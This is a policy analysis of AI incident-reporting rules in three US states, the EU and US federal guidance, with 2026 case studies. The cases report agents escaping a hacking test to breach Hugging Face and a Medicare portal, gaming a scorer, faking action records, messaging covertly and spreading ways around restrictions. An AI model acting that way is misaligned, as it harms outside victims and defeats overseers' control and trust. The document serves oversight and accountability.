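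| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code's deadlines | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

In all three states, a developer also has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

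When a reporting period starts can matter as much as its length. California's starts when a company discovers a reportable incident, so a company that is still investigating could tell the state that it hasn't yet discovered one. New York and Illinois prevent this by starting the period once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Code similarly covers cases in which a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

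None of these deadlines limits how long a company may take to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the few days between detecting the tip and telling the police.

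State reports can be very short. The official forms must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description of it and whether it involved internal use of a model, but they need not identify the model or its version. Under the Code, a company's first report must name the model and describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks. It files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report analyses the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

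Incident reports filed with the states are exempt from public-records laws, though agencies may pass them to other parts of government. The agencies must give lawmakers anonymised, aggregated figures every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These figures could show how many incidents developers report, but outside researchers won't be able to use them to connect an incident to a model.

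Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limits. All frontier developers have to report, but only those with revenue above $500 million can face these penalties.

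### What triggers a report

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

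Sidhu and colleagues set out the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm but has no such numerical threshold. The last two definitions in the table come from voluntary US guidance.

| Term | Where it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | California, New York, Illinois | (1) Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; (3) deaths or injuries that result when a frontier model escapes control; or (4) a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
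| Serious incident | EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | EU Code of Practice | A breach that a model's involvement led to, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself |
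| Control incident | US guidance | Significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or human oversight |
| Control near miss | US guidance | An event that didn't become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one |

### The federal guidance and the White House's demand

The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

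A control incident can happen during training, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. For example, an agent could cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment, without hacking anything.

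The agent must also have acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident. A company has to know why an agent acted before it can classify the event, and in the first hours it may not know. The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement. Each company is supposed to create its own severity scores, and the agencies list such scores as an area for future work.

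The last three of the ten practices concern reporting, as the National Law Review summarises them:

- **Affected parties.** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only as a route to another target. They should give those parties' response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with other companies involved in building or testing the agent.
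- **Government.** After meeting any legal duties to report, developers should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to computer systems.
- **The public.** Developers should publish information where and when the rules require it. An independent forensic audit is advisable.

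Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. The National Law Review expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and insurers and customers to adopt the definitions. California, New York and Illinois can also each designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to their own reporting rules if its standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chose this alternative would break state law if it didn't follow the guidance. Illinois also requires any federal alternative to include independent audits, so a document that only recommends them wouldn't qualify there.

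Hoefer reports that the president's new Super Intelligence Force has made the broader demand that developers disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the harm quickly. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them. Within days of the demand, the force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

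In early November, Hoefer described these arrangements as still being set up. Until the government decides which events count and who receives the reports, companies will find it hard to report "immediately", and others will find it hard to check whether they did. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, which the October guidance leaves out of its definition of a control incident. A single federal form would have to cover both jailbreaks and control incidents, and let a company report an event before it knows which kind it is.

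NIST set out its own longer-term plans, without deadlines, in Internal Report 8621, which is based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, with one part on attacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It also plans to examine what information companies should share and which logs they should keep. Participants saw a conflict because the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain users' private information.

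### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the think tank GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified EU authorities. Both could be correct under the wording of the rules.

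| Part of California's definition | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm must also reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | The agents went beyond their test, but with no reported death or injury |
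| Deception of the developer | No injury or damage needed, but the agents must have deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

The fourth part is the most open to argument. The attack began in a test of hacking skill, which wouldn't exempt it, because the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. Breaking into another company's systems isn't enough, so the result would depend on whether the agents misled OpenAI itself and how much catastrophic risk this revealed.

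The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois, since they use the same definition. Their shorter deadlines wouldn't change that, because they apply only to events that meet the definition. Article 73 of the AI Act normally wouldn't apply either, because agents in a developer's own test aren't usually a high-risk system on the market.

Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* is the clearest basis for a report to the EU. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, lists cyberattacks as an example, and sets no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also lists cyberattacks among the serious incidents companies must report. OpenAI has signed the Code's safety chapter.

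Even so, a company that wanted to stay silent could claim that it has to report a cybersecurity breach only if the breach also caused serious harm to property or another harm on the AI Act's list of serious incidents. That list doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The company could also point out that the Act excludes models used only for research or testing before they reach the market, although the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle. OpenAI's notification doesn't settle either question, because a company may notify the authorities out of caution. The European Commission could settle both with a short clarification.

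Under the US guidance, the breach would almost certainly be a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and that went beyond the scope of their test. The breach would have counted even if the agents had reached only OpenAI's own systems. But the guidance is voluntary, and it appeared three months after the breach.

### GovAI's recommendations

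GovAI argues that the current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or learns from them. It points out that the public heard about recent cases from researchers, government testers, AI companies and their victims. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because state reports are confidential and a good one might never become public. California's decision on the Hugging Face breach is much stronger evidence of a gap. The brief makes seven recommendations:

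1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace actions to the agents responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, or limited legal protections, to encourage early and candid reports.
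7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry.

The federal guidance has since included some of this as voluntary measures. For example, it covers training and evaluation, and recommends that developers preserve model weights and tamper-resistant logs after an incident. The state laws already cover internal use to some extent, because their definition isn't limited to released models. The recommendations on near misses, investigations and safe harbours are more contentious.

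#### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator that waits for them will learn slowly. The Code covers near misses only when they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident, so reports of them would usually arrive after harm has occurred.

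However, a separate clause for serious cybersecurity breaches, like the one in the Code, would cover more of the incidents that the state laws miss than adding near misses would. A near miss is an event that could have become a reportable incident, and the states' definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face breach caused real harm, but not enough to meet that definition, and it would count as a near miss only if it could foreseeably have led to harm severe enough to meet it.

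*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes another trigger for reports. Developers would write a "national security case" for each frontier system before releasing it, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't reach outside systems, it would have to report any agent that did, even if the agent caused no damage. Developers could avoid reports by making fewer or vaguer claims, so an official would have to check the claims first.

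The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. For example, the workarounds of safety controls that Anthropic found through its own monitoring could number almost 1,000 in every ten million completions. Many wouldn't meet the federal definition of a near miss, but someone would have to check. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already create a heavy workload for reviewers.

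An agency could avoid most of this by requiring individual reports only for near misses that almost caused severe harm or revealed a new way to get past a safeguard. Developers could report the rest as a quarterly count, along with the number of runs they monitored. The Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report. Severity levels would have to be fixed, because a developer that sets its own could classify every embarrassing event as minor.

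#### Independent investigations

A company that investigates itself controls the evidence and has reasons to prefer a flattering explanation. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. It also says the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation.

The state agencies must review developers' reports, but their reporting rules don't let them search a company's logs or question its staff. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether developers follow the law's safety requirements, but these audits aren't designed to establish why an incident happened. The national security proposal would require a developer to notify a government agency within 24 hours and would let the agency obtain the information it needed to find the cause.

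Investigations by a government agency would take staff and time, and would show investigators trade secrets and details of security flaws. METR needed 11 weeks to examine a single question about Anthropic's research progress, so no agency could investigate every report in that depth. These are good reasons to limit full investigations to the worst cases, such as attacks on outsiders or attempts to disable monitoring, but weaker reasons to leave those cases to the company, especially since an agency can publish its findings without the sensitive details. For smaller incidents, a duty to preserve the evidence would at least keep a later investigation possible.

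#### Safe harbours

Safe harbours are meant to reduce the legal risk of writing a candid report. Hoefer points out that such a report could help regulators and prosecutors as well as victims' lawyers. The National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal protections. This advice is sensible for each company, but it is in tension with the guidance's call to share transcripts and lessons.

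Existing state laws only partly protect developers. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and New York and Illinois don't let private individuals sue over violations of their reporting laws. But both states leave other legal rights and duties in place, so a victim could still sue over the harm an incident caused. Confidentiality alone therefore won't reassure a company that expects a lawsuit.

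IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. However, a company could use the scheme to escape responsibility for careless conduct, leaving its victims without compensation.

If the law barred courts only from using the report itself as evidence, victims could still rely on the original logs, emails and witnesses, and the company could be candid with the government without gaining immunity for the incident. The protection should also depend on filing a complete report on time, since a company that reports only after a journalist asks about the incident has done little to earn it. Nobody yet knows how many extra reports the protection would produce, so a pilot, as GovAI suggests, is more sensible than a permanent rule.

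### The burden on companies

A developer active in New York, California, Illinois and the EU might have to report one event to at least four authorities by different deadlines. It would also have to make legal judgements about whether the event meets each definition of a reportable incident, while its engineers should be stopping the agent and preserving evidence.

This burden seems modest for the large developers that the laws mainly target. The three states share a definition and ask for almost the same few facts, so one draft could serve all of them. The states can also accept a federal report in place of their own, though New York would still require a copy. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, the European Commission's draft guidance would limit Article 73 reports to violations of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A common form could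 cut duplication further without letting companies withhold information.

Too few reports may be a bigger problem than too many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relies on its own alerts could miss a large share of incidents. All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but agencies in California and New York must review only the reports from developers. Illinois's text is also firm only about developers' reports. Staff are another source of reports, and Illinois bars developers from retaliating against safety employees who disclose serious dangers or violations.

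### Open models and companies that build agents

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that rules based on training compute miss some of the most important risks. A company can build an agent on someone else's model, connect it to bank accounts and email, and have no duty to report incidents to the government because it didn't train the model itself. The original developer of an open-weight model may be unable to see what users' copies do. They want reporting duties to depend on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and to apply to the whole supply chain.

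Their most striking example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration doesn't show how often criminals use such worms, but it does show that a dangerous agent can run without using a frontier company's servers, where the company could monitor it. Their example of Meta's Muse agents, which quickly reached more than four million users, is less persuasive because Meta is probably already a frontier developer.

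Matias and Zhang also describe features of the RAISE Act that don't match its final text, including a definition of frontier models based partly on cost. Their main objection still applies, since the final definition uses compute alone. They add that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

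California's lawmakers limited their law to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating. For now, California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models.

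EU rules cover more of these cases. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems regardless of the compute used to train them, and signatories of the Code must make it easier for users, and for companies that modify their models, to report incidents. Neither rule would necessarily cover a general-purpose agent built on a small open model and sold for everyday office work.

Governments could extend reporting requirements to companies whose agents can spend money, send messages or change computer systems for a large number of users, regardless of who trained the model. These companies control the agents' permissions and often keep the logs, so they can see failures that the model's developer can't. Requiring reports from everyone who runs an agent would be less practical, because it would be impossible to enforce and would mostly produce useless reports. Under the narrower requirement, private users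 would stay exempt, and an overseer would still have to learn about a worm like the one from Toronto from its victims and from security researchers.

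## What the investigated incidents of 2026 showed

Most incident reports that companies file with governments stay confidential, so the fullest public accounts come from investigations by companies, victims, journalists and outside researchers. Four cases from May to August 2026 show how long an incident can go unnoticed, who finds it and what a shared record would need to contain.

### Four cases

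In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Some got onto the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages, found login credentials that others had left exposed, and used those credentials to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

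In June, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

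The other two cases involve Anthropic. Its model submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, according to Hoefer. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the police.

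| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic and the State Department | May and August | Not dated | Not dated | October |
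| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

The next table gives the delays in days. For Philadelphia, "late September" is taken to mean the 21st to the 30th and "early October" the 1st to the 9th. The table omits the State Department case because Hoefer gives no date for Anthropic's discovery of the forms or for its notice to the department.

| Case | Event to developer's detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice | Event to first publication |
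|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Medicare | At most 54 | At least 29 | 83 | 97 |
| Philadelphia | 65–74 | 1–18 | 75–83 | 83 |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The Associated Press dates the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of OpenAI's email gives 84 days instead of 83, so a shared record should include time zones.

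Most of Anthropic's delay in Philadelphia was in noticing the event. In the Medicare case, OpenAI also waited at least four weeks after its security team documented the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

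There were then further delays inside the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. A shared system would therefore need a monitored contact point in each country, and should record both when a company sends a notice and when someone reads it.

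### Who found the incidents

Of the four victims, only Hugging Face is known to have detected its own incident. It had cut off the attackers by 13 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. In the other three cases, the developer found the problem. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

Outsiders found several other cases that year. AISI's security staff noticed the unsanctioned actions in its July tests. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI's agents posted on a German wiki for about two months, sharing ways around its restrictions and setting up backup pages when moderators removed their posts.

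OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't address the allegation about executives. An overseer that relies on developers' reports would need a separate reporting channel for staff and outsiders, and should record who first raised each case.

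An automated alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The Next Web therefore overstates only slightly when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had found such breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

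### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unapproved message board and access the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue.

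On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service, OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. The security team took the service offline and removed the exposed credentials, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't realise that agents had been communicating through the service. Agents built a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Since the breach, OpenAI has told responders to pause the relevant activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

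None of the early events had harmed Hugging Face, so a database of completed attacks would probably have left them out. Linked reports of near misses could have shown that agents kept finding ways to communicate and get online. For this to work, each report would have to identify the test, the model and the affected service, and staff would have to compare it with earlier reports.

### What the investigators could establish

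OpenAI investigated using its own logs, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

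| Question | OpenAI's answer | METR and Redwood's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an unreleased research model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on Sol; other models may have played a small part |
| Why did agents attack? | To pass the test | Mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did agents try to hide their actions? | Its summary doesn't focus on this | About 7% of transcripts contained faked records of actions, all apparently small experiments |
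| How did training contribute? | It reinforced some cheating, and training in teamwork may have led to unapproved communication | Out of scope |
| Would existing safeguards have helped? | Monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Out of scope |
| Should staff have acted sooner? | Yes, on some early signs | Out of scope |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the secret answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's data support this explanation. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

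#### Access and its limits

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how most agents on the board behaved, so a report based on two days with it would have been much weaker than the final one. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

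The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems directly. They also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they couldn't test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic could run such a test when it reviewed Mythos 5's actions in AISI's July tests. Even when Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, the company found it very difficult to stop the attack.

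GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and sometimes described agents' deception too charitably, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. Future investigators could reduce this problem by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

OpenAI set the investigation period, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and so excluded the events in May. It could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less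 reason to worry about being invited back.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly tested its claim about monitoring. After studying the incident, the company improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same transcripts may overstate how well they would have worked in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether misconduct came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects these investigations to take weeks or months.

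### Linking an agent to its developer

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

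The companies made the connection three days later by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another online service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have confirmed the link so quickly from its records alone.

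Outside researchers usually have less information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently link them to the company. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

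Similar behaviour is useful evidence but rarely proof, since different developers' agents may use the same tools and methods. A shared system should therefore let investigators file a report with the developer marked as unknown or suspected, and revise the report later without erasing the original. To check a victim's report, developers would need to keep records of the outside addresses their agents contacted, with exact times.

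Different names for the same model cause further confusion. OpenAI's summary calls the unreleased model "Internal Model 1", while METR calls it "HPIM", short for "highly-persistent internal model". A registry identifier would prevent this, but only if the registry also covered models that developers never release.

### Searching old records

The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI to search its records for other incidents, and the search uncovered the Medicare case. OpenAI is working backwards month by month through about 50 petabytes of data from billions of training and test runs. AI models flag suspicious activity for people to check. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said the search was using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and costing more than $500,000 a day.

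By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes the company as saying it prefers to notify an organisation when its models reveal a possible security flaw, even if the information they accessed may have been meant for the public. The figure is therefore not a count of harmful breaches.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic also searched its records and found three breaches of outside organisations in 141,006 test runs, or roughly one per 47,000. Dividing OpenAI's notices by the number of runs it searched would not give a comparable rate, because one run can affect several organisations and many runs can contribute to one attack. The runs also differed in length, internet access and purpose.

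A developer can find past incidents in old records only if it has kept them and knows what to look for. An overseer should ask each company which runs it searched, what it searched for and how many flagged cases people checked. Without this information, an overseer looking at the notice date could think a company was slow to report an incident that it found only through an unusually thorough search.

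### OpenAI's own disclosure deadlines

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting against people's intentions. It promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but it also says that agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts don't clearly fit the Code's categories.

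The deadlines appear in an Australian ministerial aide's email of 18 September, which cites news coverage. OpenAI would have six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation. The email gives no deadline for cases that need a longer investigation, and no start date for either period.

As with the state laws, the effect of the deadline depends heavily on its starting date. If 12 business days had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, publication would have been due by 28 August. The public learned of the breach from the prime minister on 24 September. If the period had started only once OpenAI judged the case ready, the company could have delayed as long as it liked and still met the deadline.

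A deadline for publication also doesn't guarantee that victims hear promptly. On 15 October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised that the company would contact affected organisations as soon as it was confident it had found an incident, but he did not commit to a notification timeline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He said some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to know at once. A company could satisfy both by sending a short warning when it has reasonable evidence and a fuller report later.

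### What a few cases can teach

The cases suggest causes that developers can test for. Agents attacked Hugging Face after encountering impossible tasks, the visa applications came after a practice form failed to load, and the Medicare breach came after a failed attempt to get data elsewhere. In Philadelphia, the model was inventing tasks on live web pages, so the incident could happen without anything going wrong with the task. Developers could give agents a safe way to report that a task is impossible and prevent test agents from submitting anything to real websites.

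This is good evidence that blocked tasks can lead to misconduct, but it doesn't show how often they do. Measuring that would require looking at runs in which agents met similar obstacles and stopped. All four cases also come from developers' own training, testing or internal work. Developers were searching those records closely, so this doesn't show that customers' agents cause fewer incidents.

Some incidents at different companies may have a common cause. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models hacked outside companies. An Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Unless incident records name the tester and the test environment as well as the developer, one contractor's mistake can look like unrelated failures at several companies.

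For the same reason, these cases don't show which developers are safer. OpenAI has many known incidents partly because it is spending heavily to find them, while a company that keeps few records and searches none of them could truthfully report zero. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but comparing that with OpenAI's figure of at least five requires knowing how thoroughly each company searched.

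Delays are a slightly better basis for comparison, particularly the time between detection and notice, which a developer largely controls. But this time varied even for one developer, as OpenAI took one day in the Hugging Face case and at least 29 in the Medicare case. Anthropic took at most 18 days to notify the Philadelphia police, but by then OpenAI had already faced public criticism for telling Australia so late.

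## Combining incident reports from many developers

A developer's reports can show how its own agents failed, but not whether other companies' agents are failing in the same way. To learn that, an overseer has to combine reports that different people wrote for different purposes. There is no agreed method for doing this. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

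The work has seven steps:

1. Collect reports from developers, testers, victims, staff and the public, and give each report an ID.
2. Put the facts into common fields and keep the original text.
3. Find reports of the same event and link them.
4. Rate every event on one severity scale.
5. Remove or restrict sensitive details, depending on who will read the record.
6. Look for shared causes and calculate rates.
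7. Tell developers what to fix, and check later whether they fixed it.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) traces how gaps in the early steps cause failures in the later ones. If nobody has defined a type of harm, nobody can rate its severity, and an alert that depends on severity will never go off.

Developers can't be the only source of incident reports, because they often can't see what their agents do to outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could also collect information about incidents and file reports themselves. This would take little effort, but AISI found in its cyber tests that models didn't reliably disclose their own cheating, so an overseer should check an agent's report against logs before counting it. The paper also calls for filters, because spurious reports could easily flood a system that makes reporting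 easy.

### Two report forms

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a 29-field form that the OECD hopes governments everywhere will use. They started with 88 fields from four existing schemes, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes, and added 19 to fill gaps, such as who is reporting and how much harm occurred. Three of the four schemes were the OECD's own, and one of those was a portal for product recalls, so a field's appearance in several schemes is weak evidence that it is useful for AI.

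Sidhu and colleagues propose a form for initial incident reports and for follow-ups that update them as the reporter learns more. The receiving agency gives the first report an ID, which the reporter cites in later ones. The reporter marks each date and amount as known, estimated or unknown. The table compares this form with the OECD's.

| Information | OECD | Sidhu and colleagues | Why an overseer needs it |
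|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Optional | Required | To connect the report to test results |
| Developer | Optional | No separate field | To know whom to ask for logs |
| Country | Optional | No field | To alert the right government |
| Date of the event | Optional | Required, but can be "unknown" | To match reports |
| Date of detection | No field | Required, but can be "unknown" | To measure delays |
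| Severity | Required, with five levels from "hazard" to "disaster" | No field; asks for types of harm and numbers affected | To decide what to investigate first |
| Supporting material | Required | No field | To check the report |
| Actions taken | Optional | No field | To check whether anyone fixed the cause |
| Link to the reporter's earlier reports | No field | Incident ID | To avoid counting an update as a new event |

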